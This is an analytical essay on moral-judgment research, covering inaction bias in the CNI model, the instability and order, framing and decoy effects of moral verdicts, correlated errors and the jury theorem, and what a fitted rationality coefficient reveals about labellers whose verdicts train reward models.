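In a standard trolley dilemma, a person who refuses to divert the trolley may be following a rule against killing, or may just prefer not to intervene. Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas*, proposed the CNI model to separate these motives, using four versions of each dilemma. A moral norm forbids the act in two versions, because it harms someone, and requires it in the other two, because it prevents such harm. Within each pair, acting does more good than harm in one version and more harm than good in the other.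 Someone who cares about the norm should change their answer when the act changes from killing to saving, while someone who dislikes intervening should refuse in both cases.

The model describes each response with three probabilities:

1. With probability C, the response is the one with the better consequences.
2. If consequences don't settle it, then with probability N the response is the one that follows the norm.
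3. If neither settles it, the response is inaction with probability I and action with probability 1 − I.

In the usual trolley dilemma, where the norm forbids an act that would do more good than harm, the probability of inaction is therefore:

(1 − C)·N + (1 − C)·(1 − N)·I

The other three versions give similar equations. Researchers choose the values of C, N and I that best match the responses. An I above 0.5 indicates a general preference for inaction, and an I below 0.5 indicates a general preference for action.

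Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020), in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, summarize an experiment with 189 people that compared a verdict with a choice. The verdict question was whether the act was acceptable, and the choice question was whether the participant would perform it. C was almost the same for both (0.23 and 0.22). N was 0.32 for verdicts and 0.23 for choices, while I was 0.44 for verdicts and 0.58 for choices. Entering these numbers into the equations gives the following rates:

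| Version of the dilemma | Act called acceptable (verdict) | Would do it (choice) |
|---|---|---|
| Act causes harm, benefits outweigh costs | 52% | 47% |
| Act causes harm, costs outweigh benefits | 29% | 25% |
| Act prevents harm, benefits outweigh costs | 77% | 65% |
| Act prevents harm, costs outweigh benefits | 54% | 43% |

A companion experiment with 186 people found nearly the same difference in I (0.48 for verdicts and 0.61 for choices), though the model fitted those data poorly. Verdicts in both experiments lacked the lean towards inaction found in choices, and in the larger experiment they leaned slightly but significantly towards action. The random-walk experiments asked only for choices, so their inaction bias may not carry over to verdicts.

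The parameter I differs from the bias term b. Raising I by a given amount makes inaction more common by the same number of percentage points in all four versions, whereas a bias term matters most in close cases and very little in clear ones. The CNI model's last step is closer to a lapse that favors one button, because by then the response no longer depends on the case.

### The dispute over what I measures

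Baron and Goodwin criticized the model in *Consequences, norms, and inaction* (2020) and restated their case in a 2021 response. Their central complaint concerns the two versions in which consequences and norms agree. They call an answer that goes against both "perverse", and the model's estimate of I depends on such answers.

They illustrate this with a choice between two cancer-screening tests. A health provider can offer all its members a test that saves 1,000 lives, or offer a better test that saves 1,100 to a randomly selected half. Suppose half of the participants favour equal treatment, half favour saving more lives, and almost nobody picks an option that is both less equal and less effective. Then C is 0.5 and N is 1, so the term (1 − C)·(1 − N) is zero and the parameter I disappears from every equation.

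The original dilemmas produce perverse answers, and Baron and Goodwin argue that most of these come from ambiguity. In one version, a vaccine would kill as many people as it saves, so approving it is supposed to have worse consequences than not approving it. In another, the participant decides whether to kill a comatose patient for organs that would cure five other people's unspecified "health problems". A participant who imagines that the five have severe heart disease and thinks the comatose patient will die anyway could favour the killing on reflection. The model would treat this answer as if neither consequences nor norms had guided it.

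The norms are also uneven, since a duty to save people is generally weaker than a duty not to kill them. This is partly because someone obliged to save every life would have no time for anything else. In most of the original dilemmas, preventing harm also requires overturning another person's decision, which people may have separate reasons to avoid.

Baron and Goodwin give an example of how this unevenness could affect the estimates. In their starting case, C is 0.40, N is 0.67 and I is 0.50, so there is no preference for inaction. They then suppose that the norms requiring action are weaker, which lowers the rate of action by 20 percentage points in the two versions with those norms. The estimate of N falls to 0.33 and that of I rises to 0.75. In the model, these values indicate a strong general preference for inaction, although only the strength of one kind of duty changed.

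Gawronski and colleagues had replied to the original critique that the model doesn't depend on perverse answers in this way. In their view, C and N measure how much responses change between versions, and I captures whatever tendency remains, like the intercept in a regression. They report that the model fitted the data in 21 of 23 published studies. They also rechecked the six basic dilemmas and found that changing the norm had the intended effect in five. Removing the sixth, about an abduction, changed the significance of only one of 24 comparisons.

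Baron and Goodwin point out that a good fit doesn't answer the objection about interpretation. If participants read several dilemmas in the same unintended way, the equations can match their answers and still give the wrong values for C, N and I. The screening example also shows that estimating I is impossible when nobody gives a perverse answer.

The evidence that I measures a stable trait is weak. When Gawronski and colleagues estimated each parameter separately from odd- and even-numbered dilemmas, the reliability was 0.65 for C and 0.67 for N, but only 0.35 for I. They suggest this is because I comes last in the sequence. If people had a general preference, those who favoured action in one version of the dilemmas should also have favoured it in the others, but Baron and Goodwin found essentially no such consistency. I may still be useful for comparing group averages, but it would be a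 poor guide to how far a particular judge leans towards action or inaction.

The two sides disagree less about the meaning of I than their tone suggests. Gawronski and colleagues accept that a high I could reflect either a general response bias or an aversion to causing harm, and that this aversion could be a moral principle. Baron and Goodwin likewise call inaction bias a potential moral principle, but leave open whether it also appears outside ethics.

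### Yes, no and acceptable

Some of the lean towards action comes from the question rather than the act. An act can be acceptable without being obligatory, so a person may call it acceptable, which the CNI model counts as favouring action, yet choose to do nothing. That alone could explain why the model's I parameter, which measures a general preference for inaction, is lower for verdicts than for choices, even if people who give verdicts aren't biased towards action.

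People may also tend to favor "yes" or "no" regardless of the question. In the random-walk experiments, "no" always meant doing nothing. The researchers varied which key meant "no" but not the wording, so a preference for saying "no" would have looked the same as a preference for inaction.

A researcher can separate these by asking half the participants whether an act is permissible and the other half whether it is wrong. Let τ be the threshold of permissibility and y a bias towards answering "yes". The log-odds of judging the act permissible are β·(V(A) − τ) + y with the first question and β·(V(A) − τ) − y with the second. If 73% answer "yes" to "Is it permissible?" and 50% answer "no" to "Is it wrong?", the log-odds are 1 and 0. Their average, 0.5, is the part due to the act, and y is also 0.5. This assumes that people treat "wrong" as the exact opposite of "permissible", which some may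 not. The method removes the bias towards "yes" from the estimate, but any reluctance to approve of intervening remains in the part due to the act.

### Is the lean a mistake?

Many people believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it. On this view, killing one person can be worse than letting another die, even if nothing else differs between the cases. If they are right, some of the lean towards inaction isn't bias, because doing nothing is the better option more often than a count of the deaths would suggest.

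Verdicts alone can't settle the matter. Consider a judge for whom killing one person to save another is morally neutral, but who has a bias of 1 towards doing nothing. The formula contains:

V(do nothing) − V(act) + b = 0 + 1 = 1

A judge with no bias might instead think that killing is 1 unit worse than letting die. The formula then contains 1 + 0, which is also 1, so the two judges are equally likely to give any particular answer in every dilemma that contrasts doing with allowing. A million more verdicts would give a precise estimate of the sum but wouldn't show how to divide it between bias and moral view, just as they couldn't separate a habit of saying "wrong" from a strict threshold.

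Response times also don't help distinguish a sincere moral view from a bad habit. They can show that a constant enters at every step of the comparison, as Cohen and Quinlan found, but either a view or a habit could enter there.

Philosophers disagree about whether doing harm is morally worse than allowing it. James Rachels argued in 1975 that the distinction has no moral weight of its own. He described a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance, and another who intends to do the same but finds the child already drowning and watches. The second man seems just as bad as the first. Shelly Kagan also rejects the distinction, but he warned in 1988 against generalizing from such matched pairs, since a factor that makes no difference in one case may matter in another. His warning also applies to the bias term, because using a single constant b means assuming that the difference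 between doing and allowing adds the same amount in every case, which many defenders of the distinction would deny. They can also argue that a duty to prevent all harm would take up so much time that people would have little life of their own, whereas a duty not to cause harm usually wouldn't.

Evidence about the source of the lean towards inaction could also come from choices where morality isn't at stake. Baron and Goodwin cite research in which people preferred harmful omissions to harmful acts even in decisions that affected only themselves. They suggest testing whether the people who lean towards inaction in moral cases also do so in non-moral ones, and say they know of no such test. A strong correlation would suggest a general habit, since a rule against harming others doesn't explain reluctance to change one's own plans, but it wouldn't prove that the habit gives the wrong answer in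 moral cases.

Another test is to reduce people's capacity to think. If the lean is an unconsidered default, it should matter more when β falls, whereas a fixed moral weight should still count for the same amount of value. Gawronski and colleagues, who describe the responses as judgments, report two experiments in which an extra mental load raised I from 0.47 to 0.52 and from 0.46 to 0.55, with no significant change in C or N. This suggests that some of the lean is a default. But the load may also have made people more cautious about approving acts they hadn't fully understood, which is a reasonable policy. Even if people clearly leaned less when they thought more, that would be evidence of error only to someone who already trusts the considered verdict over the quick one.

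## Are moral errors independent?

A reward learner can multiply the probabilities of separate verdicts only if their errors are independent, meaning that once we know the values of the options, learning that one verdict is mistaken doesn't change the probability that the next one is. If β times the value gap is 2 and three verdicts agree, a learner that starts at even odds ends at odds of about 400 to 1 that they are right. But if whatever produced the first verdict also fully determined the other two, the odds should stay at the 7.4 to 1 that the first verdict alone supports.

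### Asking the same person again

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked people for moral verdicts on the same six dilemmas three times, with six to eight days between sessions. In each dilemma, an agent could cause one person's death so that five others would live. Participants rated whether the agent should do it, from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with 4 meaning "Neither". The researchers changed the agents' names between the first two sessions to make people less likely to remember the cases. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* reports analyses of answers from 288 people for the first two sessions and 241 for all three.

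Between the first two sessions, people changed their rating 49% of the time and reversed their verdict, crossing the midpoint, 14% of the time. The reversal rate ranged from 8% for the Transplant dilemma to 20% for the Gas dilemma. The average reversal was 3.56 points, although two points, from 3 to 5, would have been enough. The average correlation between a person's two ratings of a dilemma was 0.66. Between the second and third sessions, it was 0.74, and 12% of verdicts reversed.

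In an earlier study, Helzer and colleagues (2017) asked people for yes-or-no verdicts on five dilemmas twice, at least eight days apart, and also found a correlation of 0.66. But they correlated each person's average answer across the dilemmas, whereas Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong averaged the correlations for individual dilemmas. A person's average should be steadier than any single answer, because errors on different dilemmas partly cancel, so the matching figures don't show that single verdicts were equally stable in the two studies. Retest correlations for other moral questionnaires range from 0.44 for an interview about moral reasoning to 0.82 for agreement with general statements about purity. Verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas don't look unusually unstable by comparison, though the scales and delays differed.

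A change of mind isn't necessarily an error, since people may have thought of a good reason. About 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, but these people accounted for only about 19% of the reversals. Scores on three measures of open-minded and reflective thinking predicted reversals weakly or not at all. People who had reversed a verdict between the first two sessions were also more likely to reverse it again by the third (odds ratio 4.94), whereas someone who had found a good reason should stick with the new verdict. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that most changes probably didn't come from reasons, but acknowledge that people are often wrong about why they changed their minds.

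Repeated reversals are consistent with independent errors. Even with independent noise, a verdict that has reversed once is more likely to reverse again whenever some verdicts are closer to a toss-up than others. Let p be the probability that a person approves of the act in any given session. They reverse between two sessions with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p is 50% and about 2% when p is 99%. If a quarter of the verdicts are toss-ups and the person gives their more likely answer 99% of the time on the rest, the overall reversal rate is 14%. Nearly nine out of ten reversals then come from toss-ups, which have a 50% chance of reversing again. The toss-ups could be due to a low β or to a small value gap.

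Under the model, half of those who reverse once should reverse again, whatever β and the gap are. To reverse twice, a person must approve, disapprove and approve again, or do the opposite. These sequences have a total probability of p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p), which is half the probability of a first reversal, 2p(1 − p). Lasting changes of mind would bring the share who reverse again below half.

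If the noise were independent, a reversal rate of 14% would imply that about 8% of the people who hadn't reversed would do so the next time, which gives an odds ratio of about 11. The reported ratio is less than half of that, so some of the changes may have lasted. But the comparison is rough, because the regression gives each participant and each dilemma its own baseline, which absorbs some of the differences that produce the effect, and because people could also move to "Neither". Counting how many reversers reversed again would be a better test.

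Reversals also look close to independent across the six dilemmas. The last column below shows the pattern expected if everyone had the same chance of reversing on a given dilemma and a reversal on one made reversals on the others no more or less likely.

| Dilemmas on which a person reversed | Observed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 41% |
| One | 33% | 40% |
| Two | 16% | 16% |
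| Three or more | 5% | 4% |

Slightly more people than expected reversed either none of their verdicts or many of them, so some people may be a little steadier than others. But most reversals came from the many people who reversed one or two verdicts, not from a few who answered carelessly throughout.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that unstable verdicts are poor data for moral theories, because two incompatible verdicts on the same act can't both be right. This is a good reason not to rely on one person's verdict from one day. For a learner, though, independent errors are the easiest kind to handle, because they tend to cancel as verdicts accumulate. But retesting can't detect a mistake that a person makes every time. In their study, each participant also saw the dilemmas in the same order in the first two sessions, so any order effect would have made their answers look more stable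 than they were.

### Influence from earlier cases

That influence can be large. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) varied the order of hypothetical moral cases and found that it affected professional philosophers' verdicts about as much as those of two comparison groups. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they then looked for conditions that would reduce the effect, using results from 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

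Every participant gave moral verdicts on two cases about a runaway boxcar that would kill five people. One case was Switch, in which the agent diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. The other was either Push, in which the agent pushes a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which the agent drops someone into its path through a trapdoor. Ratings ran from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

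| Case | Average rating when shown first | Average rating when shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

On average, people rated diverting the boxcar slightly good if they saw it first and slightly bad if they had just judged one of the other cases. They gave Switch and Push the same rating 24% of the time when Switch came first and 45% of the time when it came second.

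The order of the cases affected philosophers about as much as it affected other academics. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated their two cases the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. Half of all participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were asked to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case. They took about twice as long as the rest, but the order affected their ratings just as much. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) still consider it far from settled whether moral philosophers have expert intuitions.

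At least some of the order effect is probably a mistake in one order or the other. The shift could instead come from learning, if judging Push first makes people notice something troubling about Switch and so leaves the later verdict better informed. That may explain the effect in people who have never met these cases. But 77% of the philosophers said they already knew about trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect, the view that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. They had much less to learn from seeing Push first, yet the effect was no smaller among them, or among the philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand.

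It's less clear that order also affects people's principles. In the 2012 study, philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect differed by 16 percentage points depending on the order of the cases they had just judged. In the larger study, support was 59% in one order and 62% in the other, which is not a significant difference.

In the threshold model, we could represent this influence by adding a constant c to the log-odds of "wrong" when the person has just called another act wrong, and subtracting it when they have just called another act permissible. For an act exactly at the threshold, a c of 1 makes the probability of "wrong" 73% after a verdict of "wrong" and 27% after a verdict of "permissible". A learner that leaves out c treats the second verdict as independent evidence, even though the first partly influenced it. Showing the cases in random order keeps this influence from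 biasing the whole sample in one direction, but each person's second verdict still depends on their first.

Rankings create an even stronger dependence. If one person ranks nine responses from a language model by harmfulness, a developer can extract 36 pairwise comparisons. Many of these follow from others, because there are only 362,880 ways to rank nine responses, compared with almost 69 billion ways to answer 36 separate questions. If the person misreads the most harmful response and ranks it as the least harmful, that single mistake produces eight wrong comparisons, which the Bradley-Terry model treats as independent errors.

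### The other options on the list

Errors can also depend on which other options are available. Under Luce's axiom, adding a third option leaves the odds between the first two unchanged. This fails when the new option is nearly identical to one of the others. In the best-known example, a company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical to its red one, and the Boltzmann formula wrongly predicts that some drivers will switch to the new bus.

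The formula fails here because its random utility derivation gives each option an independent random error, but a commuter who overrates the red bus will overrate the blue one too. Errors in moral verdicts could be correlated in the same way. Suppose people are evenly split on whether it is worse to steal from a friend or to lie to him by letter. If we add lying to him by telephone, theft should still get about half the verdicts, and the two lies should split the rest.

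The philosopher Peter Unger made a more surprising prediction, that most people would refuse to kill a heavy man to stop a trolley but would favour killing him over doing nothing if the agent had several other ways to intervene. Wiegmann and Meyer (2015) tested this in *When killing the heavy man seems right* by asking for a verdict, "Which option should Carl choose?" A train was about to kill nine workers. In one version, Carl could push a heavy man in front of it or do nothing. Another version added four interventions that would kill between two and five people instead.

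| | Push the man | Do nothing | Another intervention | Odds of pushing over doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 46 people | 36 people | not available | 1.3 to 1 |
| Six options | 45 people | 15 people | 26 people | 3 to 1 |

Of the 60 people who picked one of the original two options from the longer list, 45 picked pushing. If the axiom held, about 34 would have, and the difference was statistically significant. In an earlier experiment with Unger's own wording, the odds doubled from 5:1 to 10:1, but the effect was not statistically significant. Very few people in that experiment chose to do nothing, so it couldn't reliably detect a change of this size.

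These results contradict the formula as a description of pooled verdicts, but they don't show that anyone became more favourable to pushing. The share of people who picked pushing hardly changed (56% with two options and 52% with six), while the share who picked doing nothing fell from 44% to 17%. Perhaps people who objected to pushing had chosen to do nothing only because there was no other alternative, and preferred to throw a switch once they could. Some of them may still have thought pushing worse than doing nothing. Doing nothing and throwing a switch would then split the votes of people who reject pushing, like the two buses.

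A further experiment is harder to explain this way. Wiegmann and Meyer asked "Should Carl do the proposed action?" about pushing alone, either before or after people had judged the six-option version. 29% said yes when the question about pushing came first, compared with 74% when the same question came second. There was no third option for people to choose, so the longer list seems to have changed their views about pushing itself. Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer also tested lay people and moral philosophers in *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*, and found that adding irrelevant options raised the overall ratings for pushing.

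Wiegmann and Meyer suggest that the longer list draws attention to the number of deaths, or makes people think more deliberately. They also suggest that intervening seems more likely to be right when there are five ways to do it and only one way not to. A utilitarian might say that the longer list helps people think clearly, while someone who believes in strict rules against killing might say that it corrupts their judgment. We can't tell from the verdicts which list produces the errors.

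Better evidence comes from individuals, although the choices were hypothetical. Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, described disasters to 51 students and asked "which program would you choose?" One programme offered a 40% chance of saving 25 people and another a 30% chance of saving 33. The third was a decoy that was clearly worse than one of the other two. For example, a 40% chance of saving 22 people is worse than the first programme, and a 25% chance of saving 33 is worse than the second. Each student saw the same two main programmes twice, with a different decoy each time.

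Most students made the same choice both times. If those who switched did so through independent noise, about half should have moved towards the programme that beat the decoy and half away from it. Instead, 84% of the switches were towards that programme when the decoy was worse in one respect, and 76% were when it was worse in both. The pattern disappeared when the decoy was worse than both main programmes. Vote-splitting between different kinds of people can't explain this result, because the same students answered both versions. Hao and Lewis found similar effects, of varying strength, in dilemmas whose features weren't all numerical. They also discuss the possibility that choosing the option that beats a decoy is reasonable for someone who can't calculate precisely, since clearly beating another option is some evidence that an option is good.

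The axiom is also doubtful as a standard for correct moral verdicts. In a case Joe Horton described in 2017, you can save two children from a collapsing building, but only by sacrificing your arms. If you could reach only one child, it would seem permissible either to make the sacrifice and save that child or to save no one. If you could save both with the same sacrifice, it seems wrong to save only one, but still permissible to save neither. Adding the option to save both has made one of the original acts wrong and left the other permissible. Someone who gives these verdicts needn't have made any error, and a learner could represent them only by letting the value of an act depend on what else the agent could do.

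Showing only two options at a time avoids decoys, but it doesn't fix this problem. A worker who judges that saving one child is wrong may be thinking of the second child, even if the questionnaire doesn't list that option.

### Errors that people share

Learners usually rely on large numbers of people to cancel out individual mistakes. This fails when something, such as the wording of a question, pushes everyone in the same direction. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also gave their participants a choice between two programmes for dealing with a deadly disease or a nuclear accident. In the disease version, 800 people were expected to die. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. Half the descriptions said how many people would "be saved" and the rest how many would "die".

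Among philosophers who saw a description for the first time, 32% chose the risky programme when the description mentioned people saved and 79% when it mentioned deaths. The figures for other academics were 43% and 83%. David Mandel has proposed that people may reasonably read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe programme better than the stated numbers suggest. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this reading should have the same effect the second time a person faces such a choice, but the second answers were closer to an even split. The effect was also no smaller among experts on framing, who presumably knew that the numbers were exact.

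We can work out how much a shared influence reduces the value of extra people. Code each verdict as 1 or 0, and let s² be the variance of one verdict and ρ the correlation between any two. The variance of the sum of n verdicts is the sum of their variances, n·s², plus the covariance of every ordered pair, n(n − 1)·ρ·s². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

s²·(1 + (n − 1)·ρ) / n

The average of m independent verdicts has a variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent verdicts:

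m = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

| Verdicts collected | Effective number at ρ = 0.01 | At ρ = 0.1 | At ρ = 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 4.5 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 4.5 |

If people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent verdicts can't exceed 1/ρ, however many people we ask. At a correlation of 0.1, a hundred verdicts are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and a million are equivalent to just under ten.

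The last column corresponds to the philosophers' choices. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin to pick one wording and shows it to everyone. Each person is 32% or 79% likely to choose the risky programme, depending on the wording. The average is 55.5%, so one answer has a variance of 0.555 × 0.445, or about 0.247. Two people's answers are correlated only because the coin toss moves both probabilities 23.5 percentage points above or below the average. Their covariance is therefore 0.235², or about 0.055, and ρ is 0.055/0.247, or about 0.22. Even a survey of every philosopher would be less informative than five independent answers.

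A learner that treats correlated verdicts as independent can become far too confident. Suppose 60 out of 100 people say that act A is better than act B, and β times the gap between the acts is 1. A learner that assumes independence multiplies the odds in favour of A by e^20, or about 485 million. If the hundred verdicts carry only as much information as nine independent ones, then as a rough correction the margin of 20 shrinks to about 1.8, and the learner should multiply the odds by only about 6.

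ρ is hard to measure. If everyone reads the same wording, the answers look just like independent answers with a different average. Schwitzgebel and Cushman could measure the effect of wording only because they varied it. Agreement across many cases doesn't measure ρ either, since ρ should count only shared errors, and people may agree that murder is worse than lateness because they can all see that it is.

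Culture is a harder case because nobody can assign people to a culture at random. Researchers can compare societies, as in the experiments that found a stronger lean towards inaction among Chinese students than British ones. If that lean is an error, asking more students in the same country would do little to correct it, and sampling more societies would help more. If errors within a society have a correlation of 0.1, a hundred people from one society provide about as much information as nine independent verdicts. Ten people from each of ten societies provide as much as about 53, provided errors in different societies are unrelated. But societies may also differ in what they value, so some of their disagreement may not be error.

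### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting large groups comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose a group must decide between two answers, one of which is correct. If each member is more than 50% likely to be right and their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. It approaches 0 if each member is less than 50% likely to be right.

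The Bradley-Terry model with a positive β meets Condorcet's conditions because it gives everyone a better than even chance of picking the better option, however small the gap, and treats their errors as independent. Anyone who fits it to pooled verdicts on a pair of acts has therefore assumed that a large enough majority is almost certainly right. When β times the gap is 1, a single person is right 73% of the time and a majority of eleven is right 95% of the time. When it is only 0.1, a single person is right 52% of the time, but a majority of 1,001 is still right 94% of the time.

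The theorem's conclusion can fail even when most people are fairly reliable on average. Suppose that each person is 80% likely to be right in four cases out of five, but in the fifth something misleads everybody and each person is 40% likely to be right. Each person is then right 72% of the time overall. The table compares majorities of such people with majorities of people who are 72% likely to be right in every case and err independently.

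| Size of group | Majority correct, independent errors | Majority correct, one misleading case in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72% |
| 11 | 94% | 84% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 80% |

Large groups get nearly all the ordinary cases right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so their accuracy settles at 80%. A group of eleven does slightly better than a group of a thousand, because a small group's majority sometimes gets a misleading case right by luck.

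Later versions of the theorem allow for correlated votes. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that a majority can still be more reliable than its average member if the correlation is low enough. In 2004, Franz Dietrich and Christian List considered jurors who all rely on the same evidence. In their model, adding jurors can't raise the majority's accuracy above the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. For moral verdicts, the shared evidence might be a description of the case, a common upbringing or an intuition that humans evolved to have.

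A clear majority of the philosophers preferred the risky programme under one of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's two wordings, and a clear majority preferred the safe one under the other. If the wordings describe the same programmes and one programme is better, the majority is wrong under one of the wordings. Adding more philosophers under that wording will only make the learner more confident in the mistake.

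## What a fitted rationality coefficient says about moral competence

A β fitted to a person's own verdicts does not measure moral competence, because it can be just as high for someone who is reliably wrong as for someone who is reliably right. But the name "rationality coefficient" makes β sound like a grade, and a developer might well use it as one by hiring the labellers with the highest β or giving their verdicts more weight.

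### Reliability or conviction

Suppose Ana and Ben each compare theft with lying, and lying with lateness. Ana sees a gap in wrongness of 1 in the first pair and 2 in the second, and her β is 2. Ben sees gaps of 2 and 4, and his β is 1. For both, β times the gap is 2 for the first pair and 4 for the second, so both call theft worse than lying 88% of the time and lying worse than lateness 98% of the time. Ana sees smaller differences but judges them more reliably. More comparisons would not reveal this, because the data determine only β times the values. A high fitted β may mean that a person is reliable or that they have strong convictions.

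Modellers avoid this problem by fixing either β or the values in advance. Some set β to 1 for everyone, which leaves no coefficient to interpret. Others assume everyone has the same values, so a person whose verdicts follow those values twice as steeply gets twice the β. If that assumption is false, a person who feels every moral difference twice as strongly as other people gets the same β as a person who judges twice as carefully.

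Response times could help distinguish a cautious person from one with clear impressions, as long as a step takes both of them equally long. In the random-walk account, a person picks an option once it is b steps ahead. Someone with clearer impressions, with b = 5 and a 60% chance that each step favours the better option, is right 88% of the time after an average of 19 steps. Someone more cautious, with b = 10 and a 55% chance, is also right 88% of the time but needs about 76 steps. Response times can't show whether a person's impressions are clear because they see a large gap between the options or because they perceive small gaps accurately.

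### What a retest measures

Asking people the same questions twice measures their reliability without anyone having to know the right answers. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, 14% of moral verdicts reversed within about a week. If p is the probability of a person's more likely verdict, the reversal rate is 2p(1 − p). Setting this equal to 0.14 gives p = 0.924, so the log-odds of that verdict, ln(0.924/0.076), are about 2.5. Under the threshold model, the log-odds equal β times the distance between the act and the threshold of permissibility.

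The conversion assumes that all the verdicts were equally far from the threshold, that errors in the two sessions were independent, and that nobody really changed their mind. The distances clearly weren't equal, since reversal rates for individual dilemmas ranged from 8% to 20%, which convert to 3.1 and 2.1. People probably also differed in how far they were from the threshold on the same dilemma. The earlier mixture of one quarter toss-ups and three quarters near-certain verdicts also produces 14% reversals, but β times the distance is 0 for the toss-ups and 4.6 for the others. If some people remembered and repeated their first answers, 2.5 is too high.

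A retest also can't show which verdict is right, because someone who reaches the wrong verdict 92% of the time reverses 14% of their verdicts, the same share as someone who reaches the right verdict 92% of the time.

### A consistent judge and an accurate one

Suppose two judges compare pairs of acts whose true values always differ by 1. Judge 1 has β = 1 and no bias. Judge 2 has β = 4, but in half the pairs a bias term of −1.5 counts against the better act, perhaps because that act involves intervening.

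| | Judge 1 | Judge 2, pairs without bias | Judge 2, pairs with bias | Judge 2, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β × (gap + bias) | 1 | 4 | −2 | |
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 98% | 12% | 55% |
| Same verdict when asked again | 61% | 96% | 79% | 88% |

Judge 2 is much more consistent than Judge 1 but much less accurate. Converting the retest figures to β in the same way as before gives 1.0 for Judge 1 and 2.7 for Judge 2. Fitting β to the share of correct verdicts, which requires knowing the right answers, gives 1.0 for Judge 1 and only 0.2 for Judge 2.

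A learner given only Judge 2's verdicts would have no evidence of the bias. It would infer that the other act is better in the biased pairs, and that Judge 2 usually recognizes this. Adding more judges like Judge 2 would improve accuracy little if they all had the same bias. A majority vote of eleven such judges would be right about half the time, compared with 95% for eleven judges like Judge 1.

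### Calibrating β against a known reward

To measure accuracy, a researcher needs some cases with known answers. Ghosal and colleagues create such cases by giving a person a reward function and asking for feedback that serves it. They then find the β that makes the person's feedback most probable. If the feedback is a set of comparisons with the same reward gap between the two options, β is the log-odds of a correct answer divided by that gap. Someone who picks the better path 88% of the time when it is worth 2 units more has a β of about 1.

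The researchers tested this in gridworlds, small maps of coloured squares whose colours determine the reward. They calibrated β for each simulated person using four random reward functions and five responses to each, then inferred an unknown reward from five more responses. When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β produced much better inferences than a default of 1 and did about as well as the true β.

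Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases, who were short-sighted, paid too much attention to extreme rewards, or were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Fitting β helped with the first two biases but not with optimism. Even when it helped, the learner often did much worse than one that knew the person's exact bias.

With optimists, the fitted β varied from one reward function to another, so a β measured on one task was a poor guide to the next. With extremely short-sighted people, β was stable and the formula described their behaviour well, but a learner using it still did worse than one that modelled the bias. Many different rewards explained the behaviour about equally well, so the learner couldn't identify the true one. A stable β and a close fit therefore don't guarantee that the learner has found the right values.

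The researchers also ran a study with seven people, who chose routes for an assigned goal and gave no moral verdicts. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations, where they had deliberately made the controls slippery. It mattered less for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Seven people are too few to say much about how β varies.

This procedure requires telling people what to value, which Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult in some settings. People can easily set aside their own tastes to steer a robot towards blue squares, but in ethics there is no undisputed list of values to give them. A researcher could ask people to judge as a utilitarian who counts every life equally, and score their verdicts against that theory. But the resulting β would measure how well they apply an assigned theory, and a good lawyer might do that very well even for a theory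 they find abhorrent. The results for optimists are also a reason to doubt that the same β would apply when people use their own moral views.

### Scoring the utilitarian answer as correct

Psychologists have fitted a close relative of the Boltzmann formula that requires an answer key. Georg Rasch developed it for educational tests. In the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty:

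P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

*Use of a Rasch model to predict response times* applies the Rasch model to dilemmas such as whether to push a man in front of a trolley to save five people. It counts the utilitarian answer, pushing, as correct, so "ability" means a tendency to give utilitarian answers. The paper acknowledges that it could just as easily have defined ability by the opposite answer. A person with an ability of 2 has a 73% chance of giving the utilitarian answer to a dilemma with a difficulty of 1. Counting the other answer as correct changes the two numbers to −2 and −1. The chance of a utilitarian answer is still 73%, but whoever ranked highest in ability now ranks lowest.

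The Rasch model gives everyone's curve the same steepness, and ability moves the curve sideways, as a bias term or a personal threshold would. Ability therefore describes which way a person leans and isn't a form of β either. The model would need a separate steepness for each person to describe how reliably they judge.

The researchers used the model to study response times, not competence. Joshua Greene had proposed that people first react intuitively against killing and must override this reaction by reasoning to reach a utilitarian answer. If so, utilitarian answers should be slower. But people are slower to give any answer that is unlikely for them, so a fair test needs cases where both answers are equally likely. In the Rasch model, these are the cases where ability equals difficulty. In the original five datasets, the two answers generally took equally long in such cases.

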